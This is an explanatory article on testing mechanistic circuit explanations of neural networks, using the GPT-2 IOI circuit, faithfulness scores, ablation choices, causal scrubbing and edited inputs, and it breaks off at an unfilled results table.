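# Partial mechanistic explanations: testing whether a circuit account of a neural network holds beyond its training distribution

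## What a circuit explanation is and how it can be partial

A circuit explanation is an account of how a neural network produces one particular behaviour. Its author identifies a small part of the network, claims that this part produces the behaviour, and describes the computation it performs. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internals of trained networks. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the parameters, so the resulting computation has to be discovered afterwards. Most circuit explanations are incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts incompleteness first among the limits of the approach, since an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. An incomplete explanation may still match the network on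 every input its author tried, so whether it matches on other inputs has to be tested separately.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output. Its weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers, or lists of numbers called vectors, that its components output for each input, so they change with the input.

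Most circuit research studies transformer language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which its components read from and add to. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position in the text so far, then copies over transformed information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at a single position. Finally, the network converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, which a standard formula turns into probabilities.

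The final residual stream is the sum of the input and every component's output, so it makes sense to ask what one component contributed. But the contributions are not independent, because each component works on the outputs of earlier ones, and removing one can change what later ones do.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that someone claims is responsible for a given behaviour. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation and seeing how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over some set of inputs, or its activation on another, randomly drawn input (resampling ablation). *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) treats these replacements as forms of activation patching, a name that researchers use mostly when they choose the second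 input on purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" with one component's activation swapped for its activation on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. The swap cannot show whether the component also carries information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

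The best-known circuit of this kind is in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They found 26 heads that are mostly responsible for this behavior. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. To run this circuit by itself, they replaced every other head's activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is which while preserving the grammar.

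### Where and what

The IOI account makes separate claims about location and algorithm. The first is that particular heads perform the task at particular token positions. The second is that they do it by finding the names, discarding the one that repeats, and outputting the one that is left. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) formalizes this distinction by defining an explanation as a pair (*S*, τ), where *S* is the circuit and τ maps the circuit's activations to values of the algorithm's variables, such as whether a name is a repeat. The mapping is consistent if running part of the network and then applying τ gives the same result as applying τ first and then running the corresponding step of the algorithm.

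A circuit explanation can identify the right components but misdescribe the algorithm they implement. The 26 heads in the IOI circuit include induction heads, which earlier research had found to continue sequences that have appeared before. In the IOI circuit, they help signal that a name is a duplicate. Someone who found the right heads and assumed they had their usual function would have misdescribed the circuit. Ablation mostly tests whether the right components have been identified. If the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated, the components inside are enough to produce it, but this is little evidence of what each of them computes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, note that researchers have automated the search for circuits in various ways but have done relatively less to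 explain the components.

### Which data the explanation comes from

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as some reference set of data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. Both terms depend on the choice of reference set, which here could be either the network's training data or the data the researcher used to build the explanation.

The set of inputs a researcher uses to find a circuit is usually far narrower than the network's training data. GPT-2 small learned from millions of web pages, while Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. An ordinary sentence about one person giving something to another, worded in a way that no template covers, is in-distribution for the network but out-of-distribution for the explanation. Other inputs are out-of-distribution for both. Friedman and colleagues trained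 small transformers to close brackets in sequences nested up to ten deep, then tested them on deeper ones. The networks still chose the right closing bracket about 75% of the time, so a network does not necessarily fail on out-of-distribution inputs.

The choice of data can affect both halves of an explanation, the location and the description. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples of a concept with different but equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which human annotators assigned very different meanings to the same internal directions, depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

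### An account that is right on every example studied

Suppose a network computes max(*a*, *b*), the larger of two numbers, and *b* is at least as large as *a* in every example a researcher examines. The researcher concludes that the network outputs *b*, which matches its output on 100% of the examples. If the researcher then draws *a* and *b* independently from the same continuous distribution, *b* is larger only half the time, so agreement falls to 50%. The network gives the correct answer throughout.

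One might hope that ablation would have caught the mistake. It need not. A simple way to build such a network uses the identity

max(*a*, *b*) = *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*),

where ReLU is a standard operation that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. One connection carries *b* straight to the output, and a single unit computes the correction ReLU(*a* − *b*). On every example with *b* ≥ *a* the correction is exactly zero. Ablate the unit by setting it to zero, to its average over the examples, or to its value on another of the examples, and each time a zero replaces a zero. The circuit "just the connection from *b*" therefore passes all three ablations with a perfect score, and the missing unit accounts for the whole failure on the other half of the inputs. What exposes it is a single pair with *a* larger than *b*.

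### Why a correct answer is not a faithful one

In the max example only the explanation ever errs. Real networks make mistakes too, and then there are more ways for things to turn out. For the sentence about Mary and John, with "Mary" as the correct answer and only the two names in play, the possibilities are these:

| Network's answer | Explanation's answer | Does the explanation match the correct answer? | Does it match the network? |
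|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Mary | Yes | Yes |
| John | John | No | Yes |
| Mary | John | No | No |
| John | Mary | Yes | No |

The last column shows faithfulness, and the one before it shows task accuracy. The two columns match when the network is right. When it is wrong they are opposite, because an explanation has to reproduce the network's mistake to be faithful, and giving the right answer makes it unfaithful. With more than two possible answers, the explanation can also make a different mistake from the network's, which is both inaccurate and unfaithful. Friedman and colleagues observed both cases in the last two rows in simplified versions of their bracket networks. Some versions failed where the original generalised well, and another slightly outperformed it.

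Comparing overall accuracies is a weak test of whether an explanation matches the network. If both are right 90% of the time on a two-answer task, they may agree on every input or on as few as 80%, depending on whether they make mistakes on the same inputs. High agreement is even easier to achieve when the network rarely errs. GPT-2 small prefers the correct name in 99.3% of IOI sentences, so a rule that always gives the correct name agrees with it 99.3% of the time but reproduces none of its errors.

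Actual circuits behave somewhat like that rule. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored four IOI circuits against the network's own choice. With mean ablation, the circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the network's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on held-out examples of the task.

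The literature's use of "faithful" makes it easy to confuse task performance with agreement with the network. Wang and colleagues called a circuit faithful if it "can perform the task as well as the whole model". A common later score, used in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), measures how strongly the circuit favours the correct answer, on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full network scores 1. A circuit can score above 1, which means it outperforms the network it is supposed to explain. How to choose among such scores is a separate question, but for predicting what a network will do, the relevant measure is how closely the circuit agrees with it.

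### Three kinds of incompleteness

An explanation can leave out components, cover only some inputs, or describe the computation correctly without deriving it from the weights. These gaps often occur together but need different remedies.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their IOI circuit is missing components. They left the MLPs running throughout. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them together destroyed the ability to do the task, so the MLPs contribute something that the circuit's attention heads don't account for. Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which take over copying the name only when the regular heads are ablated. This makes missing components harder to find, because ablation itself changes which components matter. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 more combinations of head and position to the original circuit,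 the share of the network's errors it reproduced on held-out sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on the correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Matched random extensions recovered less. At least for this network, then, much of the circuit's failure to reproduce errors came from what it omitted.

The account "it outputs *b*" is faulty because it holds only for a limited range of inputs. Rewritten as "it outputs *b* whenever *b* is at least as large as *a*", it has no exceptions, so part of the fault is in how widely the author claimed it. With language models, it is harder to see where an account stops holding. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four standard tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit from one variant still worked on another. Circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction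 for 86, and in neither for 7. One of the tasks lists objects in boxes and asks what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. That seems fair, though these circuits kept only 5% of the network's connections, and some of the shortfall may come from components that a larger circuit would have included.

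An explanation can also be partial because nobody has shown why its description is correct, even if it is correct everywhere. For example, the max network outputs the larger number for every pair, but a researcher could arrive at that description just by testing many pairs. Sharkey and colleagues call descriptions shallow when they connect a component only to inputs or outputs, and deeper when they include the causes and effects in between. The IOI account is a mixture of the two. For the heads that copy names, Wang and colleagues multiplied the internal representation of a name by the head's weight matrices and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head, so the copying follows fairly directly from the weights. But their evidence for why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John" comes from patching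 experiments, which are measurements on sampled sentences.

An agreement score cannot establish whether a description will match the network on untested inputs, even if it matches on every input tried. For the max network, the weights settle the question. If *a* is larger, the correction adds *a* − *b* to *b* and gives *a*; otherwise it adds nothing and leaves *b*. These two cases cover all pairs of numbers, including untested ones. Without this analysis of the weights, the claim about untested pairs is an extrapolation from the tested ones.

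## Stating the explanation and scoring it against the model

"GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by ignoring the repeated name" is a fair summary of the IOI circuit, but no experiment could refute it. Which components do the ignoring, and in what sentences? How often could the network do something else before the summary became false? A researcher who wants to test the account has to settle five things in advance: the components, the computation they perform, the range of inputs, the output to compare, and the size of error allowed. The result is longer and less elegant:

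> Wang and colleagues list 26 heads and their token positions. On new sentences built from the 15 IOI templates, these heads at those positions detect the name that occurs twice, steer attention away from it and copy the other name to the output. With every other head's activation set to its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, the network still favours the same name as the intact network in at least 95% of all sentences, and in at least half of those where the intact network is wrong.

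The two thresholds are arbitrary, but this version of the claim can be shown to be false. It fails because Zhang and colleagues found that the original circuit reproduces 14.2% of errors, far short of half. The claim also doesn't cover sentences outside the templates, so anyone who wants to rely on the circuit there has to write and test a wider claim.

### Three ways to compare outputs

Let Δ be the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Call it Δ_M for the full network and Δ_C for the circuit, meaning the network with everything outside the circuit ablated. The share of logit difference recovered on one sentence is

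100 × Δ_C / Δ_M.

At 100%, the circuit favours the correct name by the same margin as the network. Above 100% its margin is larger, and a negative value means that the circuit and the network favour different names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out two ways to turn this percentage into a score for a whole dataset. One can average Δ_C and Δ_M and then divide, as Wang and colleagues did, or divide for each sentence and then average the percentages.

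The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the network and the circuit give to every possible output *y*:

D(p_M ‖ p_C) = Σ_y p_M(*y*) ln [ p_M(*y*) / p_C(*y*) ].

The KL divergence between the network's output distribution and the circuit's is zero when the two are identical, and it becomes large when an output that is likely under the network has very little probability under the circuit. A simpler measure is the rate of identical predictions, the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the network have the same top answer.

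These scores can disagree badly. Take four sentences with the following margins:

| Sentence | Network's margin (Δ_M) | Circuit's margin (Δ_C) | Same name? | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | Yes | 175% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Yes | 150% |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | No | −100% |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | No | −100% |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 50% | 31% |

The model and the circuit both have an average margin of 2, so by Wang and colleagues' method the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. Both also choose the correct name in three of the four sentences. But they choose the same name in only two, and averaging the percentage recovered on each sentence gives 31%. If the two names share all the probability, the mean KL divergence is about 0.81. A baseline that ignored the sentence and gave each name a probability of one half would do better, at 0.39.

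An explanation can also score well on KL divergence and poorly on the rate of identical predictions, or the reverse. When the network is almost undecided, a tiny change in probability flips the answer but barely moves the KL divergence. When it clearly favors one answer, a much larger change may leave the answer the same. KL divergence is more useful when the network's confidence matters, and the rate of identical predictions is more useful when only the answer matters. An average logit difference should be reported with the results for individual sentences, because large errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

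### Causal scrubbing

All three scores compare outputs, so they only weakly test claims about what each component computes. In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a stricter procedure, causal scrubbing, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis about what a component computes implies that some of its activations are interchangeable. If a head only detects whether a name occurs twice, its activation on one sentence with a repeated name should work just as well on any other such sentence. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits and measures how much the model's performance drops.

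One of their toy examples is a network that reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and a further component C is irrelevant. A single run of the test goes like this:

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct answer, "yes".
2. Work backwards from the output. For D, draw another input with the same combined result, such as (1, 9, 2).
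3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on whether the first number exceeds 3. It does not, so (2, 7, 8) will do. For B, draw one that agrees on the second number, such as (0, 5, 1).
4. Continue back to the inputs. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 2 and take the other two numbers that A reads from a random input.
5. Give C its activation on a random input.
6. Run D on this mixture and compare the output with the reference answer, "yes".

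If the hypothesis is right, D still receives one "no" and one "yes" and outputs "yes", even though almost nothing is left of (5, 6, 7). The researcher repeats this over many reference inputs and averages the loss, a penalty that is small when the network gives the correct answer a high probability and large when it is confidently wrong. The result usually appears as a percentage:

loss recovered = 100 × (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_network).

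Here L_network is the loss of the intact network and L_baseline is the loss after an agreed amount of damage. A hypothesis that permits no swaps scores 100% but explains nothing. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, which usually makes a high score harder to reach. A score therefore means little without knowing how specific the hypothesis is.

Chan and colleagues deliberately chose a score that averages over the network's performance on the task. Requiring a match on every output would force the researcher to explain the network's noise as well, and even a randomly initialised network would then need an explanation. An average suits their question of why the network performs well, but someone who wants to know when the network will go wrong can't set its errors aside.

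### Parentheses and induction heads

Redwood's first test case was a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each and is 99.99% accurate on randomly generated strings. Based on earlier work, the team believed that the model runs two checks. Two heads compare the number of opening and closing parentheses (the count check), and a third checks that opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones when the string is read from the right (the order check). As a baseline, the team used the network's loss when its outputs were paired with the labels of other strings.

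| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads check the count, a third checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| As above, but the count heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adding how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Adding how the order head works, position by position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both additions together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
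| Baseline: shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The broad account held up well and the detailed one less so, but the percentages make both look better than they are. About 26% of the strings are balanced. A classifier that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57, and so would recover roughly 87%. That score is so high because shuffling leaves the network as confident as before but often wrong, so the loss that counts as 0% recovered is large. Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage recovered is not very meaningful as a fraction. It works better for comparing hypotheses about the same network.

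Even those comparisons need care. The first hypothesis scored 88% despite being wrong about what the count heads check, because the wrong feature and the right one nearly always agree on these strings. The team found the mistake by plotting each head's contribution to the output. They later claimed that the count heads rely on one particular head in the first layer, and recovered 88%. Replacing that head's output with its output on a random string still recovered 84%, so most of the score did not depend on the claim.

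An early position-by-position account of the order head recovered 77%. Correcting it for how a first-layer head distributes its attention raised this to 84%. A different change, which split the order head's input at each position into several parts and drew them from different strings, also raised it to 84%. This second hypothesis claimed more, so it should have been harder to pass. Chan and colleagues concluded that mixing the parts had only diluted stray signals that the original account failed to explain, and they rejected the second improvement.

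The second case was a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Two of its heads are induction heads. Once "Dursley" has appeared in a text, they help predict its last piece, "ley", when the earlier pieces appear again. Redwood measured the loss on tokens where this kind of copying tends to help. The loss was 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 when the two heads received activations from a different text. The team expressed every later result as a share of this 0.053 gap.

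The standard story was that a first-layer head tells each token what came before it, and that the induction head looks for a token whose predecessor matches the current one and copies it. The team tested this in three parts:

- what the head copies depends only on the token itself (90% recovered);
- what it searches for depends only on the current token (51%);
- what it matches against comes only from the head that looks one token back (79%).

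Together they recovered 35%. Chan and colleagues raised this to 62% by letting the induction heads use the average attention of every first-layer head, and then to 76% by also letting them use the last three tokens instead of one or two. Leaving four first-layer heads unscrubbed in the search and matching steps gave 91%, but left what those heads do mostly unexplained. A more specific version, which treated three of them as if they always attended to the current token when forming the search, recovered 86%.

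Redwood's scores of 72% for the parenthesis checker and 86% for the induction heads can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of the loss from shuffling every label and the second is a share of the loss from disrupting two heads. The induction case does show that a widely accepted explanation, tested as a whole, left out most of the effect, even though two of its three parts looked good when tested alone.

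Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Chan and colleagues construct a game in which a model must guess an unpredictable bit. On hard rounds a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0. On easy rounds a wrong guess loses few points, so the model guesses. Suppose someone claims, falsely, that the model knows the answer on hard rounds. Under this hypothesis, a hard round is interchangeable with an easy round on which the model happened to guess the hard round's correct answer. Half the swaps therefore insert a correct guess that the model could not have made reliably, and the average score on hard rounds rises from 0 to 5. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changes, though they had not worked out how to do this in general.

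Causal scrubbing also tests an account only on the dataset that supplies the inputs it swaps. If that dataset contains only pairs with *b* at least as large as *a*, the false account of the max network would pass, just as it passed the three ablations.

### How far the score depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test, first by changing what they ablated. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating a single connection, or edge, changes what only one later component receives. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies fits the published claim best, yet when Miller and colleagues did this, the median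 score rose well above 100%.

Other changes also affected the score. Resampling clearly gave lower scores than mean ablation for whole heads, and less certainly for edges. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores further. The circuit scored higher on sentences where the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary … John") than on those where it comes second. Using more sentences to compute the mean activations raised the score, as did averaging percentages instead of margins.

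Scores varied widely between sentences even under a single method. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the network's own margin is close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

The same sensitivity appears in two other circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model, and under edge ablation it scored much better when activations were replaced with their means than when they were resampled from another prompt. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gives 0%, because the replacement activations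 carry the wrong answer. The researchers who proposed this circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so a poor score does not refute their work.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines the task. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its true computation was known. One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and the model fails, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Resampling replaces the positions with identical positions and nothing changes, so the edge can be left out. Both circuits are correct, but for different tasks. In the same way, an IOI circuit tested with zero ablation has to include the computation that makes the model output a name at all, while one tested with mean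 ablation does not.

This explains some of the variation but not all of it. The number of sentences averaged and the choice to average before or after dividing do not reflect any interesting difference in what the network is supposed to do. When a score depends on such choices, a difference of a few percentage points is not worth arguing about.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests how often picking the circuit with the best score goes wrong when the method is held fixed. The study covers 14 tasks, four in pretrained language models and ten in small transformers built to contain a known circuit. It compares pairs of circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would naturally preserve more behaviour. Each circuit gets a faithfulness score, based on KL divergence, on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, it gets a behaviour score, which is the share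 of the intact network's answers that it reproduces under resampling. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score has the worse behaviour score.

Some of the circuits were made by swapping components of known circuits for an equal number of others. Misrankings occurred among these even though no search method was involved. With resampling ablation, the misranking rate for pairs of edited circuits was 4.4–7.8% on the four language-model tasks. With zero ablation, it reached 53.4% on a task that involved completing a range of years. On that task, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on behaviour by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

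The rest came from four automated search methods. On the language-model tasks, resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method. Scoring by logit difference or by probability difference gave similar rates.

These are high rates for a score meant to choose between circuits, but most of the mistakes under resampling were small. The average loss of behaviour in a misranked pair was between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points, and with 100 test prompts, one point is one prompt. The study set no minimum difference for counting a pair as misranked, so the rates include many pairs that were nearly tied. The results give good reason to distrust a narrow lead in the score, and to distrust zero ablation more generally, but they are weaker evidence that faithfulness often selects a much worse circuit under resampling.

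The yardstick measures behaviour under resampling, so it is not independent of the kind of test it is meant to check. A circuit may also reproduce the network's answers by a different mechanism, and the paper claims only to show errors in ranking behaviour. For the year-range task, the paper scored whether the circuit's answer was valid, not whether it matched the network's. Some of the circuits are also poor, and the published one for Python documentation reproduced only 34% of its network's answers in this set-up.

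### Activations the network never produces

One explanation for these results is that ablation changes the conditions in which the remaining components work. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and a later unit activates only when this value is close to zero. The later unit is never active in normal operation, so training did not select for sensible behavior when it is. Mean ablation sets the value to 0, which activates the unit and changes the output for a reason unrelated to how the network handles real inputs.

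Zero and mean ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, if they trigger a backup. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the backup takes over when a component's output is zero, so the component appears to do nothing under zero ablation. Resampling leaves the component active but with the wrong information, so the damage is visible. Chan and colleagues recommend resampling for this reason, and because it uses only replacement activations that the component actually produces.

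Resampling does not fully solve the problem, because activations that are normal individually can form an abnormal combination. For example, two components might always output the same value, either both +1 or both −1, while a later unit responds only when they differ. Resampling one component would then make them differ about half the time and activate the later unit. Something similar happened with the parenthesis checker. To test the order head position by position, Redwood drew its input at each of up to 40 positions from a different string. One misleading position is enough to make that head signal an unbalanced string, so small flaws in the account accumulated and the scrubbed network classified most balanced strings as unbalanced. The 77% score therefore reflected both the severity of the test and the quality of the explanation.

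*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests this directly on 100 misranked pairs, selected so that the error persisted on new prompts and the behaviour scores differed by at least half a point. The experiment left both circuits unchanged but restored to some of the ablated connections the signals they carry in the intact network. In 96 cases, restoring some set of connections reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on held-out ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. Of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling, 49 were reversible.

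The search tried up to 50 random sets per pair, which makes it easier to find one that works, and a restored signal may give a circuit information that it could not have computed. So the experiment shows that the rankings depend on the surrounding signals, but it does not yield a corrected score. When a single explanation scores low, there are at least two possible causes. The circuit may lack a component that does part of the task, or it may have the right components but the ablation gives them inputs that they never normally receive. If restoring a few connections repairs the score, the next step is to find out what they carry. Information about the answer suggests that part of the circuit is missing, while a signal that is the same for every answer suggests that the ablation caused the low score.

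### What to fix before testing

Miller and colleagues listed six choices that define an ablation test and found that seven earlier studies each made a different combination.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or learned features |
| What to ablate | A component's whole output, one connection, or one complete path from input to output |
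| Replacement | Zero, a mean, noise, or the activation from another input |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those outside the circuit |
| Direction | Damage a run on the normal input, or repair a run on an altered one |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The claim determines some of these choices. The test should ablate connections if the claim specifies connections, and treat token positions separately if it specifies positions. The direction of the test also matters. A claim of sufficiency requires ablating everything outside the circuit during a normal run, which confines the signal to the circuit. Repairing the circuit's components during a run on an altered input does not do this, because the repaired signals can travel through connections outside the circuit. The replacement value depends on what the researcher counts as part of the task.

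The researcher needs to specify the score in the same way, by stating the formula, the order of averaging, the baseline for any percentage, the inputs, and the threshold for failure. It also helps to decide in advance to report the spread over individual inputs and the worst cases, and to score at least one rival circuit of the same size. If there is no reason to prefer one replacement value over another, the researcher can run the test with two of them, and the explanation passes only if it passes with both.

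## Testing with edited inputs and mutations

The scores in the last section come from sentences that all follow the same templates. To learn whether an explanation holds elsewhere, a researcher can make a small controlled edit, or mutation, to a familiar input and check whether the explanation predicts what the network does with the edited input. The edit might replace a name in a sentence or an amino acid in a protein.

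### Choosing the edits

The edits should come from the explanation. The three steps that Wang and colleagues give for IOI (find the names, remove any that repeat, output the one left) do not involve the store or the drink, so changing either should make no difference. Other edits should change the answer in a definite way. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the algorithm predicts the following:

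| Edit | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| None | Mary |
| Change "store" to "park" | Mary |
| Swap the first two names | Mary |
| Change "Mary" to "Alice" | Alice |
| Change the second "John" to "Mary" | John |
| Insert "Mary was happy" after "store" | None, since both names now repeat |

The list needs edits that should change the answer as well as edits that should leave it alone, because a rule that always answers "Mary" would fail only the first kind. Making one edit at a time also helps, because an unexpected result then has fewer possible causes.

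For each edited sentence, the researcher records the network's answer, the circuit's answer with everything else ablated, and the answer obtained by working through the written algorithm by hand. If only the algorithm's answer differs, the components are probably right and the description is wrong. If only the circuit's answer differs, the circuit may lack a component, or the ablation may be interfering with it. If only the network's answer differs, the explanation is internally consistent but wrong about the network on that input.

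Answers alone can hide a lot, since an edit may halve the network's margin without changing which name it prefers. So it is worth comparing the size of the effect too. With *x* as the original sentence and *x*′ as the edited one, the effects are

network: Δ_M(*x*′) − Δ_M(*x*), circuit: Δ_C(*x*′) − Δ_C(*x*),

and a faithful circuit should give similar numbers for both.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The circuit still controlled the verb after a change of sentence template, with 36 new pairs of singular and plural verbs, and under most small changes to sentences with a prepositional phrase. It failed only when an adverb was inserted just before the verb. This suggests where to look next, since the circuit may deliver its information to the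 position right before the verb, which the adverb now occupies. Confirming that would take another experiment.

### The IOI circuit, traced through one prompt

To derive sharper edits than those in the table, one needs to know what each group of heads is supposed to do. Researchers number heads by layer and then by position in the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. On the sentence about Mary and John, according to Wang and colleagues, the circuit works like this:

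1. At "went", the word after the first "John", the *previous token heads* (2.2 and 4.11) record that the preceding word was "John".
2. At the second "John", the *duplicate token heads* (0.1, 3.0 and, less cleanly, 0.10) attend back to the first "John" and write down where it was. The *induction heads* (5.5, 6.9 and, less cleanly, 5.8 and 5.9) use the record at "went" to find the same place.
3. At the final "to", the *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and collect this information. The S stands for subject. Their output makes later heads attend less to both occurrences of "John".
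4. Also at "to", the *name mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they find. With "John" suppressed, most of their attention goes to "Mary".

The two remaining groups also act at "to". Two *negative name mover heads* (10.7 and 11.10) lower the score of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues speculate may keep the network from being confidently wrong. Because of the eight *backup name mover heads*, ablating all three regular name movers lowers the margin for "Mary" by only 5%.

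Some of these heads keep their roles when the input changes drastically. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, with no names or grammar. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were still among the three that attended most strongly to a token's earlier occurrence, and 2.2 and 4.11 attended most strongly to the previous token. Head 0.10 did not behave like a duplicate token head, so its role seems narrower than the label suggests.

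Wang and colleagues also used edited sentences to find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The signal could mean "avoid the name John" or "avoid the name in that position", and on an ordinary IOI sentence both have the same effect. Swapping the first two names separates the two possibilities. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence is where "Mary" used to be. They took the S-inhibition heads' activations from sentences edited this way and inserted them into runs on the originals. The average margin for the correct name fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the network favoured the wrong name on average. When they replaced the names with random ones but kept the positions, the margin only fell to 2.45.

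Over six combinations of such edits, the margin was roughly

2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal),

where each signal is 1 if it is intact and −1 if it points to the other name, and the name signal is 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. The position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. One edit that should have made no difference made none: inserting activations from sentences with a longer opening, but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John", gave a margin of 3.57 against 3.56 before. The heads seem to use the distance between the occurrences and not their place in the sentence. The published three-step algorithm leaves all of this open, since "remove the repeated name" is compatible with either signal.

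### Repeating the other name

If the network distinguishes the two names by which one repeats, repeating both should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence with the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part in which John hands something over. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the correct name's average margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the wrong name ranked higher only 0.4% of the time, so the added length does not explain the errors.

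The network got worse, as the circuit account predicted, but it still preferred the right name about three times out of four in sentences where the three steps leave no name to output. Wang and colleagues didn't run the circuit by itself on these sentences, so it remained unclear whether the circuit would get worse in the same way.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI algorithm on 200 prompts of each of three types: the original IOI format; DoubleIO, where an added remark such as "Mary was happy" makes the indirect object appear twice; and TripleIO, where another remark about Mary makes it appear three times. They expected the algorithm to have no clear answer on DoubleIO and to answer "John" on TripleIO, because "Mary" would then be the most repeated name. An algorithm described in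 ordinary English can be too vague for a test to refute clearly, and the second prediction depends on how one reads this one. The published steps remove every repeated name, however often it repeats, which leaves no name to answer with on either DoubleIO or TripleIO.

The results, with each circuit's margin as a fraction of the network's in brackets, were:

| Prompts | Network's margin | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
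|---|---|---|---|
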